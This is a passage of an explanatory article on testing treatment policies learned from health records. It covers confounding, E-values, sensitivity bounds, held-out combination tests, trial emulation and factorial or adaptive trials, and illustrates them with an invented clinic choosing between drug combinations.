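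The effective sample size was only about 94 patients, which was too few for importance sampling. It was small mainly because the policy gave an anticoagulant alone to many more patients with atrial fibrillation than doctors did. Only 2.5% of all patients had received that treatment, so fitted Q-evaluation had few outcomes to learn from.

Rhee then removed prognosis from the reward. A model predicted each patient's disability from 743 characteristics known before treatment, and the new reward was the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. Rhee adjusted the penalty for early worsening in the same way, and the gain fell to +0.0025 (p = 0.291). For disability after one year, measured in 35,744 patients, the gain fell from +0.0133 to −0.0004.

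A separate analysis found no significant reduction in repeat ischaemic strokes (those caused by a blocked vessel) from statins, dual antiplatelets or anticoagulants, so it also gave no support for a large benefit.

### What subtracting the prognosis does

Rhee calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding*. Severity influences both the choice of treatment and later disability, so a reward based on disability largely reflects how ill the patient was at the start. As a result, differences in initial severity can appear as treatment effects in an algorithm's estimates.

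For the clinic's patients, a model that uses only severity predicts that 71.2% of mild cases and 44.8% of severe cases will recover. The recovery rate was 1.9 points higher than predicted for patients on ABC and 1.9 points lower than predicted for patients on AB. With this correction, even a comparison that ignores severity puts ABC 3.8 points ahead of AB, instead of 12 points behind.

The order is right, but the correction has removed more than a third of the true 6-point benefit. Most severe patients received ABC, so the prediction for them already includes much of its benefit. Rhee estimates that the correction could remove up to 27% of a statin's effect in the same way. Allowing for that would raise the gain from +0.0033 to only about +0.0045.

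The result is also hard to interpret because subtracting the prognosis should change nothing if an analysis already accounts properly for severity. In the clinic, AB and ABC differ by 6 points within each severity group both before and after the subtraction. Likewise, subtracting a number fixed before treatment lowers the value of every policy equally, so the difference between any two stays the same.

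Rhee's model already had severity among its 421 features, so the shrinking gain must have other causes, such as errors in the fitted Q-functions or relevant characteristics that the model lacked. Each reward also produced a new policy, and the adjusted three-month reward left out the standard reward's extra deduction for death and its bonus for near-full recovery. The one-year comparison is cleaner because its final rewards differ only in the subtraction. Its two confidence intervals don't overlap.

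The fourth row of the table is another reason for caution, because adjusting disability but not early worsening made the policy look significantly worse than the doctors. Rhee therefore describes the correction as a stress test, not an estimate of the treatment's causal effect. The original gain failed the test, which is a good reason not to act on it, but +0.0025 is not a reliable measure of what the policy would achieve. The correction also can't remove the influence of anything the registry didn't record.

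### Why the E-value gave no warning

For a risk ratio $RR$ above 1, the E-value used in the vasopressin study is

$$E = RR+\sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}.$$

In the last row of the clinic's table, 48% of patients on ABC fail to recover, compared with 36% on AB. The risk ratio is 1.33 and the E-value is 2, which means an unrecorded factor could explain the whole difference if it were twice as common in the ABC group and doubled the risk of not recovering. Severe illness is four times as common among patients on ABC and at least doubles that risk, so it can even reverse the result.

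The stroke policy's gain of +0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which suggests that only an implausibly strong factor could explain it. Rhee explains that E-values address unmeasured factors, whereas severity was measured and entered through the reward. That is a fair point, because E-values are calculated on the assumption that the analysis has handled the measured factors correctly.

The E-value calculation is also a problem. E-values are calculated from risk ratios, but a policy's gain is not a risk ratio, so Rhee divided the gain by its standard error and took the exponential. The result depends both on how large the gain is and on how precisely it was estimated. The same gain of +0.0101 has an E-value of 18, 36 or 302, depending on how many of the 15 repeated estimates count as independent. Rhee acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and that the result is probably too high.

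The usual E-value calculation for continuous outcomes first divides the effect by the outcome's standard deviation, which was 1.7 points for the Rankin score. A gain of 0.06 points then has an E-value of only about 1.2. Calculated this way, the E-value would have shown that a weak unrecorded factor could account for such a small gain.

### Checking covariate balance

Another check is covariate balance, which is how similar the groups' recorded characteristics are after weighting. In the clinic, 20% of patients on AB and 80% of those on ABC are severely ill, a difference of 1.5 standard deviations. Weighting each patient by one divided by their propensity brings both figures to 50%. Analysts often accept a remaining difference of up to 0.1 or 0.25 standard deviations. A larger difference suggests that the propensity model is wrong.

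*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) applied this check to the sepsis data used to learn many treatment policies. Each patient's care was divided into up to 18 four-hour blocks, with 25 possible combinations of fluid and vasopressor in each. In held-out patients, weighting improved balance for only the first two blocks. With fluids alone, which left five options per block, it improved balance for the first four.

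Spear and colleagues show that two common ways of limiting large weights only appear to solve the problem. One caps the weights, and the other divides them by their sum. Capping fails because every weight reaches the cap after enough blocks, which makes the weighted comparison the same as the unweighted one. Dividing by the sum fails because there are 390,625 possible treatment sequences after four blocks, and if only one patient followed a sequence, that patient's weight cancels out.

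Spear and colleagues conclude that existing studies of this kind are at high risk of bias, or that current balance measures can't assess such long treatments, or both. The evidence is stronger for the second. Their measure divides each difference by its standard error, and chance alone would put such a ratio above 0.25 about 80% of the time, so exceeding the usual threshold is weak evidence of bias. They recognise that the threshold may not apply here. But this gives little reason to trust the policies, because importance sampling relies on the same unstable weights.

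### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

*Sensitivity analysis* starts by assuming a limit on how strongly an unrecorded factor can influence treatment. The analyst computes the range of values each policy could then have, and relaxes the limit until the ranking is no longer certain. Kallus and Zhou express the limit as a number $\Gamma$ of at least 1:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{e/(1-e)}{\tilde e/(1-\tilde e)}\;\le\;\Gamma.$$

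Here $\tilde e$ is the propensity estimated from the records and $e$ is the true one, which may also depend on the unrecorded factor. When $\Gamma$ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. When $\Gamma$ is 2, the true odds of receiving a treatment can be from half to twice the odds estimated from the records.

Suppose the clinic did not record severity. Half the patients received each combination, so every recorded propensity is 50% and every weight is 2. With $\Gamma$ at 1.33, true propensities can range from 43% to 57%, and weights from 1.75 to 2.33. To find the highest possible recovery rate for ABC, the analyst gives the larger weights to as many recovered patients as possible while keeping the average weight at 2. To find the lowest, the analyst gives the larger weights to patients who did not recover instead.

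| Limit $\Gamma$ | Possible recovery on AB | Possible recovery on ABC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 52% |
| 1.2 | 60% to 67% | 48% to 56% |
| 1.33 | 58% to 69% | 46% to 58% |
| 2 | 48% to 73% | 39% to 64% |
| 4 | 40% to 78% | 33% to 70% |

AB is certain to rank first only while $\Gamma$ is below 1.33. Severity changes the odds of receiving ABC by a factor of 4, far beyond that limit. When $\Gamma$ is 4, the ranges include the true rates of 55% and 61% but can't show which combination is better.

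These ranges are *sharp*, meaning as narrow as the assumptions allow. If the weights did not have to average 2, the range for ABC at $\Gamma=4$ would be 21% to 81%. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) develops such bounds for learning policies.

Choosing a plausible limit is hard because analysts can't measure the influence of a factor missing from the records. Kallus and Zhou describe leaving out a recorded characteristic, such as age, to see how much the propensities change, and then asking whether a missing factor could matter as much. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) suggests comparing the bounds with those from an *instrument*, something that affects the choice of treatment but influences the outcome only through that choice. The first method relies on the judgement that the hidden factor resembles a recorded one, and the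 second on the judgement that the instrument is valid.

After setting a limit, Kallus and Zhou choose the policy with the largest worst-case gain over current care. If no policy is sure to improve on current care, the method keeps it. In a case study built partly from the hormone therapy data, policies that ignored hidden confounding did harm, while the cautious method could improve on the baseline. The method protects against such harm only if the limit is high enough. A clinic that currently gives everyone ABC and sets $\Gamma$ at 1.2 would switch to AB, and recovery would fall from 61% to 55%.

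### Hidden factors over many decisions

The effect of a hidden factor can multiply when doctors make repeated decisions. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a treatment that does nothing. Half the patients will have a good outcome regardless of treatment, and doctors are slightly more likely to treat those patients at each decision.

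Their $\Gamma$ limits the odds ratio between two patients with identical records, so it is on a different scale from Kallus and Zhou's. By this definition, severity in the clinic has a $\Gamma$ of 16 instead of 4. With $\Gamma$ at 2, doctors might at each decision treat 59% of the patients who will do well and 41% of the others. After one decision, an evaluation would estimate that 59% of patients do well if always treated. The estimate would rise to 85% after five decisions and 97% after ten, although the true figure is 50% throughout.

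To get useful ranges, Namkoong and colleagues assume that a hidden factor affects only one decision. They tested their method on the sepsis simulator described earlier, where unrecorded illnesses influenced whether patients received antibiotics on arrival and later decisions depended only on recorded measurements. They set the hidden influence at $\Gamma=5$. Their method could still show that starting antibiotics immediately was better when the assumed limit on $\Gamma$ was as high as 5.6, whereas a simpler bound could no longer show this at 1.75.

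In another simulation, ignoring the hidden factor reversed the ranking of two policies for helping children with autism who speak very little. One gave every child a speech-generating device from the start. The other began with language therapy and added the device after 12 weeks for children who were progressing slowly. Clinicians tended to add it for children they expected to benefit, for reasons that the data did not include. Standard evaluation ranked the second policy higher, although it was worse. With $\Gamma$ at 2, the range for that policy was wide enough to show that confounding alone could explain its apparent advantage.

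Assuming that the hidden factor influences only one decision may be reasonable for antibiotics on arrival, but it is harder to justify for a whole stay in intensive care, because doctors keep seeing things that the records leave out and decisions to move to comfort care often come late. According to Rawat, if hidden factors can influence every decision, the ranges stop being informative at a $\Gamma$ of around 1.5.

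*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) assumes instead that the hidden factor may influence every decision but that past treatment does not influence the hidden factor. A patient's income might meet this condition, but unrecorded fluid in the lungs would not, because the fluids that doctors give can cause it.

A limit on confounding can also be too high. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) used the same sepsis simulator but hid which patients had diabetes (about 20%). Ignoring the hidden diabetes made the estimated policy values inaccurate, especially for diabetic patients. The estimated limit worked well for diabetic patients but was too high for those without diabetes, so the method underestimated how much a better policy would help them.

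Sensitivity analysis works by changing the weights of patients who received the treatment, so it gives no range for ABC in the clinic's original lottery, where no patient received ABC.

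## How can a ranking of untested combinations be tested?

The most direct way to check a prediction is to compare it with an outcome the model was not fitted to. Using only existing records, analysts can hide some combinations from a model and see how well it predicts their outcomes. They can also compare estimates from records with the results of randomised trials, where these exist. But settling whether ABC beats AB requires giving ABC to patients, preferably at random.

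### Hiding whole combinations

The usual test on randomly held-back patients can't reveal an error about ABC, because none of those patients received it. *PerturbRx* (2026), which presents a model of how patients respond to drugs, reports a test of this kind with 186 patients and five drugs. It correctly calls this a test on new patients, not new drugs, because the training data covered all five drugs.

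A model's predictions for untried combinations can be tested by removing everyone who received a particular combination, training the model on the rest, and comparing its prediction with the removed patients' outcomes. How much to remove depends on the question. *New methods for drug synergy prediction* (2024), a review of models that predict how pairs of drugs act on cells, describes several versions of this test. An easy version removes a pair's results in one type of cell but keeps them in others. A harder version removes the pair's results in every type of cell but keeps other data on each drug, and an even harder version removes all data on one drug. The choice greatly affects measured accuracy, yet the review found that papers often don't state it explicitly. The appropriate test for ABC removes the combination everywhere but keeps other data on its drugs, since the clinic already knows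 A, B and C.

The test can be too easy if combinations similar to the hidden ones stay in the training data. If the analyst hides ABC but keeps ABD, and D is a drug of the same class as C, the model can use the data on ABD to predict the results of ABC. It may have no such close match for a truly new combination. *Multimodal AI predicts clinical outcomes of drug combinations from preclinical data* (2025) held out about a fifth of approved drugs along with all their combinations, once at random, once by therapeutic class and once by biological target. Splitting by class or target makes it less likely that a drug very similar to a hidden one stays in the training data.

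In the invented clinic, an analyst could hide each of the seven observed combinations in turn. The additive model would predict all seven exactly. A model that averages the neighbouring combinations would predict 49% for AB, the midpoint of A and B, but the correct figure is 58%. That is a good reason to drop averaging. But the additive model would pass this test whether ABC cures 64% or 44%, because none of the hidden combinations involves $\theta$.

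With more drugs, the test can come closer to the real problem. Ten drugs form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, so an analyst could train on single drugs and pairs, then predict every set of three in the records. The comparison will still be noisy, because the recovery rate among 100 patients who received a hidden combination has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The hidden patients' outcomes may contain the same confounding as the training data, as with CaML's insurance claims, so the best combinations to hide are those that a randomised trial has tested.

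### Combinations that doctors avoid

A model can do well on combinations hidden from it during fitting and badly on untried ones, because doctors had reasons for using some combinations and avoiding others. Suppose doctors have prescribed 100 of the 120 possible sets of three drugs. The drugs interfere badly with one another in 5 of those 100 sets and in 12 of the 20 that doctors avoid. A model that ignores interference is right about 95% of the combinations available for testing but only 40% of the untried ones.

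Hiding more of the 100 would not fix this. Zhao recommends splitting records by hospital and date, because random splits conceal differences between hospitals and changes in practice. An analyst could train the model on older records and test its predictions for combinations that doctors started using later, which is closer to how people would use it. But doctors presumably adopted those combinations because they expected them to work.

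### Scoring a ranking

Suppose $\theta$ is −20, so the true order is AB, AC, BC, A, B, C, ABC and no treatment. The additive model moves ABC from seventh place to first and pushes six other combinations down by one place each. Spearman's correlation between the two orders is

$$1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\times(6^2+6\times1^2)}{8\times63}=0.5,$$

where $d$ is the difference between a combination's two ranks and $n$ is the number of combinations. On the seven combinations with data, the correlation is a perfect 1.

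The correlation treats all positions in the ranking alike, but a clinic mainly uses the top-ranked combination. We can compare the additive ranking with a contrived one that puts AB first and all the other combinations in reverse order.

| Measure | Additive ranking | AB first, the rest reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's correlation | 0.5 | −0.33 |
| Pairs in the right order | 22 of 28 | 7 of 28 |
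| Loss from using the top entry | 14 points | 0 points |
| Loss from using the better of the top two | 0 points | 0 points |

Following the ranking with the negative correlation does no harm, while following the one with the positive correlation lowers recovery by 14 percentage points, from AB's 58% to ABC's 44%. Regret is therefore the better measure for a clinic that will follow the ranking without further testing. The last row matters more if the clinic will run a trial of the leading candidates. The additive ranking is a good shortlist for such a trial, because testing its top two entries would compare ABC with AB and reveal the mistake.

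With real data, the analyst has to estimate the true order too. AB and AC differ by only 2 points, so with standard errors of 5 points, a model should be penalized only slightly for swapping them. Regret works well here because patients lose little when a model confuses two nearly equal combinations. But the winner's curse affects test data too, so the analyst should identify the best combination in one half of the test data and measure the loss in the other.

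### Checking records against trials

Testing a model on hidden combinations does not show whether the analysis has removed confounding, so researchers also compare estimates from health records with the results of randomised trials. In a *target trial emulation*, they write down a trial's rules on who could join, which treatments it compared and what it measured, then apply those rules to the records as closely as they can.

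The best-known test is RCT-DUPLICATE, which tried to reproduce the results of 32 drug trials using three American insurance databases. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the findings. The researchers chose trials whose treatments, outcomes and main confounders could be captured in insurance claims, so the results show how well the approach works under favourable conditions. The database estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with the tr的 results, and 66% of them fell inside the corresponding trial's 95% confidence interval. For the 16 trials that the researchers could imitate closely, the figures were 0.93 and 88%, compared with 0.53 and 50% for the other 16. The researchers defined a close imitation after the fact, which makes this contrast less certain.

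A ranking depends mainly on which treatment does better. In 16 of the trials with a pooled database result, one treatment was significantly better. According to the published estimates, the database study favoured the same treatment in 13 of them. In the other three trials, participants had to stop some of their existing treatment when the trial began, which seldom happens in ordinary prescribing.

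One of those exceptions, IMPACT, tested what the clinic wants to know, which is whether a third drug helps patients who would otherwise take two. The trial compared an inhaler containing three drugs with one containing two in patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The triple inhaler reduced flare-ups (rate ratio 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.90). In the claims data, patients on three drugs did significantly worse (hazard ratio 1.13, interval 1.04 to 1.23). The ratio was 1.22 before adjustment, so adjusting for recorded characteristics moved the estimate toward the trial's result but closed only about a fifth of the gap. Confounding could explain some of the remaining gap if doctors add the third drug for sicker patients. Stopping maintenance drugs may also have caused flare-ups in the trial that would not occur in routine care. Wang and Schneeweiss note that such causes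 are hard to separate.

A wider review by Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, found weaker agreement across 106 comparisons from 49 studies. The correlation between emulation and trial results was 0.58, and in 79% of comparisons the two results differed by no more than chance would explain. Among the 62 close emulations, the figures rose to 0.83 and 87%. On average, estimates from the records were not much too large or too small, but errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so the estimate for two particular treatments could still be wrong. Agreement may be lower in cancer. *Target trial emulation in oncology* reports that only 9 of 21 emulations matched their trial on both the size of the effect and its statistical significance. Those nine had reproduced more of the trial's entry criteria than the other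 12.

Even these figures may be too favorable. Every emulation in the review by Wang and colleagues came after publication of the trial it imitated, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol or registration. A researcher who knows the trial's result can adjust an analysis until it agrees, or leave a failure unpublished. RCT-DUPLICATE guarded against this by registering its protocols, and it predicted the results of two trials before they came out. Both predictions agreed with the trials, but one trial's interval ran from 0.59 to 2.79, so almost any prediction would have agreed with it.

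The benchmarks also cover little of the care that this kind of ranking is meant for. The review left out behavioural programmes, and only two of its comparisons came from intensive care. It cites a follow-up analysis of RCT-DUPLICATE that linked disagreement between emulations and trials to treatments started in hospital, treatments with delayed effects and trials that made patients stop other drugs. Nobody can emulate a trial of ABC from records in which no one took it, so agreement with trials supports the estimates for AB and the other recorded combinations but doesn't test the step from those to ABC.

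### Factorial trials

A *factorial trial* randomises patients to several treatments at once. With two drugs, it has four groups (neither drug, the first, the second and both), so it can measure the interaction directly.

In *When should factorial designs be used for late-phase randomised controlled trials?*, White, Szubert and colleagues (2023) found that only 206 of 22,403 late-phase trials registered between 2015 and July 2022 (0.9%) were factorial. Most researchers who use the design want to answer two questions in one trial, so they compare everyone who received a drug with everyone who did not. That comparison can hide how the drug affects patients already taking the others, which is what the clinic needs to know. If $\theta$ is −20 and all eight groups are the same size, C appears to raise recovery by 1 point on average, although it lowers recovery by 14 points in patients already on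 A and B.

In a balanced trial of two drugs, detecting an interaction takes four times as many patients as detecting an average effect of the same size, because of the doubled standard error described earlier. With recovery rates near 50%, a trial needs about 2,200 patients for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 6 percentage points, about 8,700 for a two-drug interaction of that size, and about 35,000 for a three-drug interaction. Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, conclude that one trial generally can't study both average effects and interactions well, and that many trials meant to detect interactions are planned with too few patients.

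A published sample size can seem large enough to detect smaller interactions than it really can. *Optimizing Self-Monitoring in a Digital Weight Loss Intervention (Spark)* describes a trial of three components of a weight-loss programme, with 22 people in each of eight groups. The planned sample size is meant to detect either an average effect or an interaction of 2.4 kg. The same number of people is enough for both because the usual analysis for such designs defines an interaction as half the difference between one component's effect with the other component and its effect without it. Under the definition used for the clinic, which leaves out the halving, the trial could reliably detect only interactions of at least about 4.8 kg.

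The clinic can randomise patients between AB and ABC without estimating $\theta$. It would need about 390 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference if ABC is 14 points worse, and about 2,100 if ABC is 6 points better. According to *Sample size requirements for separating out the effects of combination treatments*, proving that both drugs in a pair contribute can take eight times as many patients as proving that the pair works. A full factorial trial is worth running when people want to know which parts of a combination they can leave out.

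One small factorial trial changed practice because it found an interaction between two drugs. *Intrapleural use of tissue plasminogen activator and DNase in pleural infection*, published in 2011, randomised 210 patients with infected fluid around a lung. Tissue plasminogen activator (t-PA) breaks down the clot-like material that traps the fluid in pockets, and DNase breaks down the DNA that thickens pus. The main outcome was the change in how much of the affected side of the chest the fluid filled.

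| Treatment | Average change in fluid (percentage points) | Patients referred for surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | −17.2 | 16% |
| t-PA alone | −17.2 | 6% |
| DNase alone | −14.7 | 39% |
| t-PA and DNase | −29.5 | 4% |

Adding the separate effects predicts a change of −14.7 for the pair, no better than DNase alone and worse than placebo. The measured change was twice as large, and the pair ranked first. Anyone relying on an additive model fitted to the other three groups would have rejected the best treatment, an error in the opposite direction from the clinic's. The interaction was about 15 points, with a standard error of about 6 by a rough calculation from the published figures, so even a trial of this size could detect it.

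The ranking depends partly on which outcome is measured. When the outcome was surgery, t-PA alone did nearly as well as the two drugs together. *Tissue plasminogen activator with prolonged dwell time effectively evacuates pleural effusions* attributes the general adoption of the combination to the trial, but the paper's own team later switched to t-PA alone, left in the chest for longer.

### Trials that change as they go

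Some rankings concern which treatment to try after the first. A *sequential multiple assignment randomised trial* randomises patients again at later decisions, often depending on how they have responded. The clinic could start 400 patients on A. If half recover within a month, it could randomise the other 200 to add B alone or both B and C. This compares two policies directly, but only 100 patients receive each option, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The result also applies only to patients who have not recovered on A, and they may respond differently from new patients.

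When decisions recur often and carry little risk, as with reminders or activity suggestions, researchers can randomise each one. Zhao recommends such *micro-randomised trials* for digital programmes, but these trials measure short-term responses better than long-term health.

An *adaptive platform trial* lets researchers add or drop treatments, or change how many patients receive each, while it runs. REMAP-CAP, one such trial, studies pneumonia in intensive care. White and colleagues describe how it randomises patients separately for several parts of their care, including the choice of antibiotic and the use of corticosteroids. Patients therefore receive randomly assigned combinations, some of which doctors might seldom have chosen. The analysis may still assume that these parts of care don't interact. *Combining factorial and multi-arm multi-stage platform designs to evaluate multiple interventions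 efficiently* recommends such designs where one treatment is unlikely to alter the benefit of another.

Early stopping makes it less risky to try a combination like ABC. Suppose the clinic gives AB to 100 patients and ABC to another 100, and drops ABC if its cure rate is at least 5 percentage points lower. If ABC truly cures 44% of patients, the clinic will drop it about 90% of the time. If it truly cures 64%, the clinic will drop it by mistake about 5% of the time.

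### From a retrospective score to use in care

Zhao arranges the evidence for a learned policy on a ladder with six rungs. The first is *formulation*, whether the states, treatments and rewards make clinical sense. The second is *identification*, whether the records can support the comparison at all. The other four are *estimation* (which includes off-policy evaluation), *stress testing*, *prospective study* and *monitoring* after launch. Higher rungs depend on lower ones. ABC fails at identification, so a high estimated value at the estimation rung adds no support for it.

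A stress test checks whether a policy still does well when the assumptions or the setting change. *Dynamic treatment regime for electronic health record*, a 2025 Oxford thesis, built simulations of four clinical tasks with noisy and missing measurements and patients who respond differently to drugs. Common reinforcement-learning algorithms performed inconsistently as these conditions varied. Simulations like these can expose a fragile policy without hurting anyone, but they contain only the drug interactions their builders put in.

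The next step is often *silent deployment*, in which the model runs on current patients but staff don't see its recommendations. A hospital can then count how often the model would rank ABC first and check whether the data the model needs arrive in time. The hospital still learns nothing about outcomes on ABC, because doctors prescribe as before.

Doctors may reject some of the model's recommendations, so patients receive a mixture of the model's choices and their doctors' choices. If $\theta$ is −20 and doctors replace ABC with AB half the time, 51% of patients recover instead of 44%. A trial of the model measures this combined result, so the same model could do better or worse in a hospital whose doctors trust it more. Zhao suggests that every study publish an "evidence card" stating, among other things, the highest rung it has reached and the share of the policy's decisions that lack reliable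 support.

### Trials of decision support

Few systems of this kind have reached a randomised trial. Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, found ten trials, five of artificial intelligence and five of other computerised support, with about 100,000 patients in total. Eight improved some aspect of care, such as how early staff recognised that a patient was getting worse or how closely they followed a protocol. Only two reduced deaths. One of these tested a model that predicts sepsis and the other tested an early-warning system. Their results show that timely warnings can help, but they do not show that a model can rank treatments.

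A trial in depression came closer to testing a ranking. The PETRUSHKA tool ranks antidepressants for each patient, taking into account which side effects the patient most wants to avoid. Its developers used the records of more than a million primary care patients and data from about 40,000 trial participants, according to Veeva's *Personalise antidepressant treatment for unipolar depression*. Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues randomised 540 people in Brazil, Canada and the UK to the tool or usual care (*A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder*). After eight weeks, 17% of the tool group had stopped their antidepressant, compared with 27% of the usual-care group (relative risk 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.88).

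At 24 weeks, depression scores were also about 2 points lower on a 27-point scale, but the researchers had scores for only about half the participants. The trial wasn't double-blind, and patients who discuss their preferences with a doctor may stay on any drug longer. HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD* quotes the lead researcher as saying that separating this effect from that of better drug choice would take a much larger trial with a different design, such as a factorial one. The tool also chooses among single drugs that doctors already prescribe, so its success doesn't show that a model can rank combinations nobody has tried.

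*Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning* reports a trial with a comparison group that better isolates the policy's effect. An algorithm chose the type and timing of supportive text messages for one group, a second group received messages at random, and a third received only requests to rate their mood. Depression scores fell by about 25% on average across the groups, and the algorithm brought no overall benefit. Without the other two groups, the fall could have been credited to the algorithm. People with milder depression did better with the algorithm, but this finding came from an unplanned analysis and needs to be tested in another trial.

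A policy for treating *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, would suit a trial better than most policies. Doctors already treat the infection with several drugs at once, and a test some weeks later shows whether the bacterium has gone. *The Helicobacter pylori AI-clinician harnesses artificial intelligence to personalise H. pylori treatment* describes a model that learned its recommendations from a European registry of such treatments, with success or failure as the reward. Its developers state that nobody should yet use it to treat patients. Because each patient needs one main decision and the result comes quickly, a trial could compare the model's choices with standard treatment without the long sequences of decisions that make sepsis policies hard to evaluate.
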